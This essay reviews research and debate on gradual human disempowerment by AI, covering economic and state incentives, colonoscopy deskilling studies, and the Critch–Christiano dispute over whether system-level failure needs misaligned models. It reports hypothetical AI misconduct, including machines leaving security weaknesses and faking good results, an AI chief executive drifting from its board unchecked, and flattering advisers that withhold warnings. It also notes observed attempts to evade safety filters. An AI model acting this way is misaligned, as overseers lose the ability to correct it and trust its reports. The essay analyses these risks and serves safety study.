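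Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference on their first move. In one test with the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third round they chose it 56.3% of the time, and M usually went on to win.

The preference came from how the model reacted to its own history. When a copy had failed to match twice, first choosing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased model would choose Q 85% of the time, but this one did so only 45% of the time. Over successive rounds, this imbalance built up until the whole group used the same letter.

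Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test AI systems in groups as well as individually. They are right that a test of the first move would have missed this bias. But a tester could have found it in a single copy by giving that copy a made-up history, so the bias is not entirely a property of the group. Replacing the model would also have changed the result, though perhaps only from one favoured letter to another, since each of the four models they tested had its own favourites. None of their groups mixed different models.

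Critics argued that this behaviour is "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that the models may have been repeating patterns from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the work but accepts that more is needed. Leakage might explain how the models were able to coordinate, but it is less obvious why it would make them choose M over Q. A group of programs settling on the letter M harms nobody, and institutions have so far had nothing to adapt to. The experiment would matter more if the same process favoured one kind of job applicant over another, which nobody has yet shown.

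### What would turn these losses into disempowerment

These losses are local, and people could reverse many of them. Employers still decide whom to hire and can ask applicants for a trial piece of work. Editors still decide what to publish, funders can pay for neglected research, and regulators can investigate high prices. Choices that help one person and harm others are much older than AI, and societies have dealt with some of these harms through rules, taxes and new ways of checking quality. None of these studies shows people losing control over an institution.

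Answers that help each user would leave everyone worse off only if the people harmed lost the means to respond. Suppose journals receive so many polished papers that they hand the reviewing to AI programs, and authors use AI to write papers that score well with those programs. Editors stop reading most papers because they don't have time. After some years, few scientists have had enough practice to judge a paper on their own. Each author got a helpful draft and each editor a helpful review, but the journals can no longer easily go back to human judgement.

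Even this would be a problem for science rather than for humanity's control of its future. To threaten that control, something similar would have to happen in many institutions at roughly the same time, including the courts, regulators and funders that would otherwise step in. If only one journal or job website declined this way, people could move to another that still worked.

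## How can people lose influence when every AI does its job well?

Scientific journals could lose the ability to judge papers without AI, even if the AI reviewed every paper well. Kulveit and colleagues think people could similarly lose their influence over a whole society, as AI takes over the work that institutions depend on people to do.

### Being needed

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence. People use one kind deliberately, for example when they vote or stop buying a product. The other kind comes from being needed. A mine owner who wants coal must keep the miners fed and willing to go underground, whether or not he cares about them. AI can remove the second kind of influence by doing the work, and they argue that it can also weaken votes and consumer choice.

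Human employees have scruples, and some will refuse an order or leak a document. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems may win key roles partly because they can pursue their instructions more ruthlessly than people would. An employer would see this as good performance.

The argument for gradual disempowerment requires only that institutions have served people tolerably well, even if people never fully controlled them. In its summary of the thesis, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, concedes that societies produce wars and pollution, but notes that humanity has still become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The economist Tyler Cowen asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He points out that one person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI. He is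 right about one person, but a million workers who strike together do have bargaining power that they could lose.

### The economy, culture and the state

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. Workers can strike or leave for a better employer, and businesses make what people with wages want to buy. If AI did most work for less than a living wage, a strike would no longer stop production. People would also have less to spend, so more of what the economy produced would go to other buyers, such as firms buying chips and electricity for their AI systems. This could happen without any manager wanting it, because a firm that kept its staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than its rivals and would lose customers to them.

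Earlier machines replaced some workers but created demand for others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could eventually compete with people at almost any mental work, including whatever new jobs appear. Much of the argument depends on this forecast.

Culture has depended on people to write stories and arguments, pass them on, and decide which ones deserve attention. This has limited how harmful a custom or belief can become, since one that ruined everyone who held it would run out of people to spread it. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas themselves, which loosens that limit. 80,000 Hours imagines media companies using AI to make ever more addictive entertainment, which changes what people want and eventually how they vote. In that scenario, an AI system told to hold people's attention would be doing its job. There is some evidence that AI affects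 human culture, such as the spread into podcasts of words ChatGPT uses often, but nobody has shown that people are losing the ability to steer their culture. AI also lets people make things that they once couldn't make because they couldn't afford an orchestra or a translator.

States depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. In Petrograd in 1917, some of the soldiers who had fired on protesters mutinied the next day, and the Tsar gave up his throne within a week. Armed drones that worked as designed would not mutiny, so a government that had them would depend less on soldiers' willingness to fire on a crowd.

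Robert Wiblin makes the historical case in his introduction to an interview with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors. For most of history, ordinary people had almost no say in government, and liberal democracy appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution, which is probably no coincidence. This is suggestive but weak evidence. The Soviet Union needed industrial workers as much as Britain did, but it didn't give them free elections. Being needed may help people win political influence, but it clearly isn't enough by itself.

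### A state that changes its taxpayers

This could happen through taxes. Suppose a state raises 100 billion a year, mostly from wages, and after automation raises the same amount, but mostly from automated firms. It is considering a health programme that costs 3 billion a year and would raise everyone's wages by 5% by keeping them fit for work. All figures in the table are invented and in billions.

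| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue from firms | 20 | 80 |
| Extra wage tax from the health programme | 4 | 1 |
| Programme's net effect on the budget | +1 | −2 |
| Revenue lost if one of four equal firms leaves | 5 | 20 |

Before automation, the programme pays for itself, so even a finance minister who doesn't care about anyone's health would approve it. After automation, it costs the state 2 billion a year, although patients benefit as much as before. A firm that threatens to move abroad also becomes four times as important to the budget.

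The steps from here to a loss of human influence differ in how well anyone can support them:

1. Observed: firms already use AI for some tasks they used to pay people to do. Most rich democracies also raise far more from people's earnings and spending than from company profits.
2. Inferred: total wages shrink, and the state replaces the lost revenue by taxing automated firms. This assumes that AI removes work faster than new work appears, and that the state can tax firms that are able to leave.
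3. Inferred: the state has less financial reason to keep people healthy and educated. Given the second step, this is mostly arithmetic.
4. Conjecture: ministers start to favour the firms over the public when the two disagree.
5. Conjecture: the state lets elections or rights decay, and people no longer have the means to restore them.

The closest real comparison for the fourth step is states that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists have long debated whether oil money makes governments less answerable to their citizens by reducing what governments need from them. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. A country that already had strong courts and parties when it automated its economy might do equally well.

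People can have influence without being needed as workers, because ministers have to win elections as well as balance budgets. Retired people do little paid work and cost the state a great deal, but governments are often afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. However, today's pensioners live among workers who are related to them and expect to retire one day. Nobody has tested whether voting would protect people as well in a country where almost everyone depends on the state without helping to fund it.

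People who accept the thesis also doubt that winning an election would be enough. 80,000 Hours describes officials who discover they don't understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change them successfully. Voters could still replace the government, but the new ministers would have the same problem.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a progressive tax on revenue generated by AI. This would help people who had lost their wages, but it would also make the state depend on automated firms for its income, which is the second step in the example. The design of the tax therefore matters, because ministers would find it harder to withhold money from a fund that citizens owned directly than to withhold a payment that needed their approval every year.

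### Owning without deciding

If people owned the automated firms, they would receive the profits and could vote at shareholders' meetings without doing any work. Cowen expects something like this. He notes that people are already copying DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for very little money, and he asks why the future shouldn't be fairly decentralised, with "plenty of human ownership to boot".

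In the interview, Duvenaud answers by comparing owners to kings. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but many monarchies ended up with a figurehead who has little freedom to act and receives only a very small part of the country's surplus. The kings kept their titles while other people came to govern and create the wealth. The comparison is partly hopeful, since power passed from kings to parliaments that served more people, but Duvenaud worries that this time it would pass to something other than people.

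Owners may also find it too expensive to use their rights. In 80,000 Hours' story, a company's board goes against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because their business strategy was far better. The board could have kept to its decision despite the fall, but other owners would have sold their shares.

Competition could shift wealth towards owners who never overrule the AI managing it. Suppose half of a country's wealth belongs to people who let AI manage it and earn 10% a year. The other half belongs to people who sometimes overrule the AI for moral or personal reasons and earn 7%. If everyone reinvests what they earn, the second group's share falls from 50% to 33% after 25 years and to 20% after 50. Nobody has taken anything from them, and after 25 years they are more than five times as rich as they were. They can easily buy food and medicine, but they lose influence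 relative to the first group if money can buy laws, and they are less able to compete for land, because the amount of it is fixed.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, disputes that handing decisions to AI is a loss. It argues that because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, AI systems with the right goals could handle complex problems better and so increase our effective control. Refusing to hand decisions to them could, on this view, be a grave mistake. AI can plainly increase people's control on a small scale. A tenant who can't follow a forty-page lease has more control over her life if an AI system explains it and drafts her objections.

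The tenant keeps her influence because she can ignore the advice or stop using the system, and the lease still needs her signature. A society would also keep its influence if it could take decisions back without too much difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues predict that this would get harder until the loss was effectively irreversible, but they do not estimate how quickly. There is a separate dispute about whether AI systems that are faithful to their users would warn them in time.

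### When one system can no longer correct another

People often use one part of society to repair a failure in another. When factories poisoned rivers, newspapers reported it, voters complained and parliaments passed laws. This is a strong reason to expect that a loss of influence in one part of society won't spread to the rest.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that harm can also spread through these connections. Economic power influences culture and government decisions, and cultural changes affect how people spend and vote. Suppose voters in the automated country want stricter rules for its four big firms. The firms supply 80 of the state's 100 billion in revenue and can threaten to leave. They also advertise in the media where voters learn about the proposal. The officials who would write the rules have relied on AI for their analysis for years and may be unable to check it. Each of these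 factors weakens the public's response a little, even if no AI system malfunctions.

Several small losses of influence can combine into a large one. Suppose people have three ways to stop an abuse, through a boycott, a press campaign or a new law, and each works half the time, independently of the others. All three fail in 12.5% of cases. If each one's chance of success falls to 30%, all three fail in 34% of cases, nearly three times as often. These numbers are also invented. A modest improvement in all three would likewise make uncorrected abuses much rarer.

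Fixing one system can also make people more dependent on another. A state that taxed the firms heavily and paid everyone an income would protect people from the market, but they would then rely on the state for nearly everything they had.

*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, an online discussion of the thesis, gives a current example of culture affecting the other two systems. Some people working on AI have come to feel patriotic about it and think their country must build it first. A government can encourage that feeling to win support for its policy, but may struggle to calm it afterwards. If the public believes the country is in a race, companies find it harder to slow down and ministers find it harder to suggest doing so. This is plausible, although some arms races have ended in treaties.

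### Doctors on the days without AI

The later stages of the argument are about a society that doesn't exist yet, but one early stage can be tested now, which is whether people who rely on AI for a task become worse at doing it alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Recent AI systems analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

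Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

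Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After the clinics introduced it, the doctors found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Since the AI was switched off during these examinations, no test of its output could have detected the decline.

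Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the markings become less motivated and focused when working without them. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have been healthier. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls that a potentially significant gap and thinks unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain.

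Another of the study's results makes the decline harder to interpret. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the second period, down from 28.4% before they had it. Either their own vigilance had fallen so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case at least part of the apparent loss of skill isn't real. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for cancer, did not change.

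A newer trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres rather than confirmed adenomas, so its detection rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

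| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Their examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| Use of AI in the "after" period | On other days | None |
| Detection rate without AI | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |

The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors still includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The two studies also tested different conditions. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, doctors could recover their skill during an outage that lasts months, but might not during one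 that lasts an afternoon.

There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, draws reassurance from a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the Polish researchers, replying to letters about their study, wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question.

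### Using AI and deferring to it

Even a confirmed loss of skill would fall short of disempowerment, because the doctors still decided what to remove and could overrule the AI. People would lose influence only if they handed over the decision as well as the task.

Figures on how many people use AI can't show how often they do this. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors performed 1,088 examinations with AI, and a survey of AI use would count them all. But their detection rate was 28.3% before AI and 26.7% with it, a difference that could be chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been unenthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

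Hospitals can also reject AI tools that don't help, as they should. Zhou reports that her hospital in California tried a similar system for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with AI and 41.8% without it. The unit did not keep the system.

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with tools that do help. The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI and 39.5% while they used it. A hospital that took the AI away so that they could practise working alone might expect to miss more polyps in real patients. After the AI was gone, their rate was 36.3%. They had not become worse at working alone, but once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, they had not clearly improved either.

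In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating every lost skill as a harm. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor who no longer has to search each frame might inspect the folds of the bowel more thoroughly. They think this shift becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Some of that practice could use simulations, which wouldn't deprive any patient of the AI's benefit.

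## Does every system-level failure trace back to misaligned models?

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its user wanted. If instead only misaligned systems could cause this loss, then stories of gradual failure are about faulty models, and each model a company repairs is evidence against those stories. AI researchers argued about this at length in 2021, and again in 2025 when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on gradual disempowerment.

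### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. The main one, which he calls the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another because they can make deals faster than people can. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

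People get cheap and plentiful goods, so nobody can easily show a court that the companies are doing harm. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

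Critch then changes the details, but each version ends the same way. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more business and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch calls what these versions share a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue when someone interferes with one part of it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier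 to change the whole group's mind.

In the Production Web, competition to produce drives the outcome. If one company holds back, another takes its business. Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not prevent the outcome, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. On this view, the GPT-4o rollback corrected one model without changing the competition between companies.

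He thinks we arguably need work on individual systems too, and compares the two approaches to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. He also thinks some such processes could protect people, such as competition to find good ways of regulating AI.

### The chief executive that obeys

In the discussion below Critch's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, replied that she thought the story described ordinary misalignment, because the management software does not serve the goals of the people who own or use it. Christiano agreed. Critch had written that the companies' true objectives were opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce good business practices, which sounded to Christiano like a description of misaligned firms. He also asked why machines that could secure electricity and build factories would not put the same effort into securing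 food and air for their owners.

Critch answered with the example of a company whose chief executive is an AI system. At first the system meets the board regularly, and the board's comments keep its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, and its rivals are holding fewer of them, so the board tells the system to consult it less. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. All the boards wish the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

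Critch considered this system highly, though not perfectly, aligned because it follows the board's instructions. He blamed the outcome on the boards' failure to bargain with one another.

Christiano thought the system was plainly misaligned. If it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board wants, it has the fault that alignment research tries to prevent. An agent who takes your property and returns it only if you check every day is not working for you. An aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading.

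Critch's example combines two situations. In one, the system predicts that the board would object to an action but takes it anyway because nobody is checking. Christiano is right to call that misalignment. In the other, the system can't reliably predict what the board would prefer, and it makes more mistakes as the board meets less often. It might misjudge how much profit the board would give up to keep a factory open in a struggling town, but it could hardly misjudge whether the board members want to stay alive. The example therefore explains how people might gradually lose influence over decisions better than it explains how they might die out.

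Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the meetings involve. The system seems only slightly misaligned if a few people can correct it in a couple of days, but badly misaligned if correcting it takes as much effort as training it did.

### A million nearly perfect decisions

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is unsafe to round a number very close to 1 up to 1. He pointed out that 1 to the power of a million is 1, while 0.9999 to the power of a million is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴).

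Suppose AI systems make a million important decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a serious error. We should expect about 100 errors, and there will almost certainly be at least one. The calculation gives the chance of avoiding disaster only if the errors are independent, any one of them would cause disaster, and nobody repairs any of them. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.

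| Assumptions about the errors | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| Independent, all fatal, none repaired | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Independent, all fatal unless repaired, 90% repaired in time | 0.005% |
| Independent, all fatal unless repaired, 99% repaired in time | 37% |
| Independent, all fatal unless repaired, 99.9% repaired in time | 90% |
| Independent, one in 1,000 fatal, none repaired | 90% |
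| All fatal, but they happen together or not at all | 99.99% |

The last row describes a million copies of one model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared flaw. Failure is unlikely, but if it happens, every copy fails at once. Real errors probably fall between the first row and the last, because many companies use the same few models in different ways.

The calculation also doesn't work well if 0.9999 measures how closely a decision matches what people want, which is nearer to Critch's meaning. If a million separate decisions each give people 99.99% of what they could have had, the total is also 99.99%. The losses multiply only when each step builds on the one before, as when an AI system trains a successor that trains another. Even then, 99% would remain after 100 generations, and losing half would take about 6,900 generations.

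So the arithmetic doesn't show that nearly aligned systems lead to disaster. But the table does show why the automated chief executive is worrying. A board that meets less often catches fewer errors. If the share of errors repaired in time fell from 99.9% to 90%, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 90% to 0.005%, even though the AI system itself was no worse. People could measure how far competition reduces checking.

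A reader of GideonF's *The Many Paths to Permanent Disempowerment* (2025) proposed a more general version of this question, asking how many AI systems there can be, and how much their alignment can vary, before stable human influence turns into runaway disempowerment. An answer would be more useful than a single power of 0.9999.

### Could aligned AI arrange the cooperation?

Kosoy accepted that AI systems faithful to different owners could still harm each other's owners, just as fishing fleets harm each other when each takes as much as it can. But she thought people with aligned AI could ask it to design a way to cooperate. She also thought AI systems would have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if there were even a small chance that others would do the same. Another participant asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't propose a deal to their boards and then negotiate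 it with the other companies.

The pricing experiments give this idea some support. Language models running competing firms kept prices high without an agreement, so AI systems can sometimes hold back when that benefits their owners. However, each model could see its rival's prices. A board can't easily see how often a rival's board consults its AI system, so boards would find it harder to tell who was breaking a deal.

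Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, expected governments to step in. If AI advisers didn't lie about an approaching catastrophe, they would tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated competition was going to kill them. A few countries produce much of the world's output and could force others to slow down. They have also avoided nuclear war with one another. Shulman thought that aligning AI systems reasonably well with their individual users would remove a large majority of the risk.

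Critch was less confident. In his personal judgement, there is at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures will loosen their control over AI this century until humanity dies out against its will, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system will take over.

Their disagreement depends partly on how much it costs to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was extremely low. He estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest only 95%, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the fall is only about 31%, so his rough estimate overstated the loss, in favor of Critch's position.

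A larger handicap changes the result. In the earlier example, owners who sometimes overruled their AI earned 7% a year instead of 10%. A small investor with that handicap would keep only about 7% of their original share after the same growth. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he thought those who ignored human values could gain a real advantage early on. Nobody in the discussion had a measurement of that advantage.

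Critch also argued that the parts of each society that care most about production would cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves could. Christiano asked him to imagine that the United States and China both make widgets. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms for free would lose out to one that sold them, so he saw no reason for the two industries to work together against everyone else. Critch replied that highly automated companies would be good at negotiating deals that benefited both sides. That may be true, but aligned companies could negotiate such deals too. Christiano made the stronger case, because Critch never gave a concrete example of the cooperation his story depends on.

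An aligned AI system can still fail its owner through poor judgement. One participant described two countries whose military AI systems are loyal but bad at judging how an enemy will react. Each system advises its government to threaten instant retaliation, each government agrees, and a war follows that neither wanted. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such a decision to systems with such poor judgement. He may be right, but if they did, the causes of the war would be the systems' incompetence and the leaders' misplaced trust.

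Christiano doesn't claim that every failure comes from misalignment either. He thinks AI progress creates or worsens many existential risks besides misalignment. He does claim that intent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web.

### One cause among several

In the story Christiano published in 2021, people keep fixing AI systems until the machines control the sensors. Christiano said in the discussion that "every single machine in the story is misaligned", although the story can seem to support Critch because it has many machines, a great deal of competition and no single villain. He called the machines misaligned because they do things they can easily tell their operators wouldn't want. They all work to make the results look good in hindsight, whether or not people really get what they want. For example, the machines that build the sensor networks deliberately leave weaknesses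 for attackers who will help make the results look good.

He also listed other ways people could have avoided the outcome, such as seeing it coming and making deals to prevent it, or having better decision-makers in charge of their institutions. Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for a newsletter on alignment research, thought each depended on a failure of alignment as well as a failure to coordinate, and would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either one. A failure can therefore trace back to misaligned models and still have other causes.

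Some people define alignment as building AI systems that produce good outcomes, which makes every catastrophe caused by AI traceable to misalignment by definition. Christiano dislikes this definition. An intent-aligned system, which tries to do what its operator wants, can still make mistakes or serve an operator who wants something harmful.

### The dispute since 2025

Kulveit and colleagues raised the question again, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes their view further in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. He thinks that even if each system is aligned with its user and developer, people will by default keep handing over power until AI controls the future, and that humanity is unlikely to survive this for long.

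Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), which he describes as very rough. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding most of the power, because somebody would still own the machines. He accepts that most citizens could lose their influence this way, but doubts that everyone would.

Davidson doubts that the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if they had truthful, superintelligent advisers. The advisers would warn them of the danger in advance, and there are few enough of these leaders to make a deal. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI, but guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

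In a reply to Davidson's post, Jan Kulveit wrote that the two sides needed to say what they meant by alignment. He thinks gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on misalignment if an aligned system is one that does "what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that it does depend on misalignment if an aligned system is one that carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from these different definitions, because few people would expect a system that served all of humanity's considered wishes to disempower humanity.

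Kulveit also questioned whether the people at the top control their institutions. He thinks the head of a large company or state is often more like its servant. If a government uses AI systems throughout its administration and they are loyal to the state as an institution, ministers may be approving decisions they have no real power over. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why ministers wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

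Kulveit and Duvenaud make the same comparison with kings. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. This weakens the comparison, because a violent revolt by AI systems would be a sudden takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit responds to the hope that aligned AI will solve the problem later by asking how people will get such an AI. On the current path, a powerful company or government will probably build the most capable systems and shape what they are loyal to. By then, weaker AI systems will already have changed that institution and made it less dependent on people. Kosoy's plan to ask aligned AI to design cooperation would therefore depend on who was asking. An ordinary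 citizen would be relying on a system that someone else had built for their own purposes.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes each person will have a faithful AI of their own. It is less effective against Davidson, because a company or government that controls the best AI systems still contains people. To show that those people would lose power too, Kulveit needs his claim that leaders serve their institutions, which is harder to establish.

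Davidson tried to make the best case for the view he doubted. In his scenario, companies know how to build truthful AI, but customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side, and governments prefer advisers that justify what they are already doing. Companies stop offering truthful systems, and eventually even their own staff don't have one. When disaster approaches, no AI system warns anyone. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still didn't consider it a large threat, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects, and employees would have strong reasons to keep a truthful model for themselves.

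Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers more highly, so some evidence supports part of his scenario. The word "aligned" is also hard to apply in this scenario. If a customer asks for a flattering adviser and gets one, the system has done what its user wanted, but the user may be worse off. Christiano's honest chief executive would help only if boards chose to buy honest systems.

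Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests why people might make such choices without noticing what they lose. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), he argues that people who think mainly in economic terms often overlook the loss of autonomy because the short-term benefits of efficiency tend to be easy to see and measure. He defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you, and applies this to families, communities and nations as well as to individuals.

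The board that stopped consulting its chief executive fits this description. It could see how much faster the company had become, but it had no measure of its ability to take back control if the system or a rival turned against it. Similarly, Christiano's calculation about savings shows that cautious investors keep most of their wealth as long as others respect their property, but it can't show what happens if others stop.

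### What a fix should tell each side

Someone who agrees with Christiano, Kosoy or Davidson that faithful models would remove most of the danger should treat a successful model fix as evidence against gradual failure stories. Their argument relies on AI systems that tell people unwelcome truths and behave well when nobody is checking, so a repair that made a model honest in new situations would be strong evidence. The GPT-4o rollback is weak evidence even on this view, because GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the faulty update. A repair that only taught a model to avoid complaints could be one of the fixes in Christiano's own failure story.

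Someone who agrees with Critch or Kulveit should give a fix less weight, but still some, because misaligned AI would make gradual failure more likely on their view too. Suppose two people each put the chance of a gradual loss of control at 11%. The first thinks 10 of those percentage points depend on misaligned AI, and the second thinks only 3 do. If research halved the danger from misaligned AI and changed nothing else, the first person's estimate would fall to 6% and the second's to 9.5%. These figures are invented, and a single rollback would change either estimate far less.

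The second person should also look at what the fix cost and how competitors responded. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to withdraw an embarrassing update, so the rollback is little evidence that companies will hold back when doing so is expensive. Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI more, so it is stronger evidence, although a replacement soon followed. If rivals also delayed their models instead of taking OpenAI's customers, that would be evidence against the race Critch describes.

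On Critch's view, a fix could also do some harm. He thinks companies deploy AI once it is reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, which may be well before it is safe for society as a whole. A repair that makes a model reliable enough to run a department could therefore lead people to hand over that department sooner. Anyone who makes this argument also has to accept that a fault nobody can fix would delay the handover and give people more time.

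## What can model tests, conversation studies and incident reports detect?

Both sides of the dispute over alignment need to know whether people are losing influence over society, and a repaired model is poor evidence about that. Companies, researchers and regulators also test models before release, study real conversations, and record incidents in which AI causes harm. All of this evidence concerns something smaller than a society, so people could collect it carefully and still miss a society-wide trend.

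### Tests of a single model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that examining a model by itself can't settle most questions about safety, because the answers depend on how and where people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline at work. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to make it refuse to write emails, including honest marketing.

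Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they allowed exceptions. They thought it made sense to train a model to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because such images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also thought it made sense to study models when the worry is that people will rely on wrong legal or medical answers. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it. The two positions are fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that testing models was useless.

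Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company can recognise misuse more easily from an account's hundreds of requests than from a single request. The same reasoning applies to gradual disempowerment, even though it doesn't require misuse. Some effects should become visible only when researchers look at many accounts, or at people who have no account. For example, the AI-written cover letters on Freelancer.com were ordinary letters, and no test of the model that wrote them would have shown that employers could no longer learn much from a letter.

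Companies now test far more than they did in 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long and covers help with weapons and hacking, honesty, political even-handedness, conversations with suicidal users, and the model's welfare. Some of the findings are subtle, such as a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently although it was unsure. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked.

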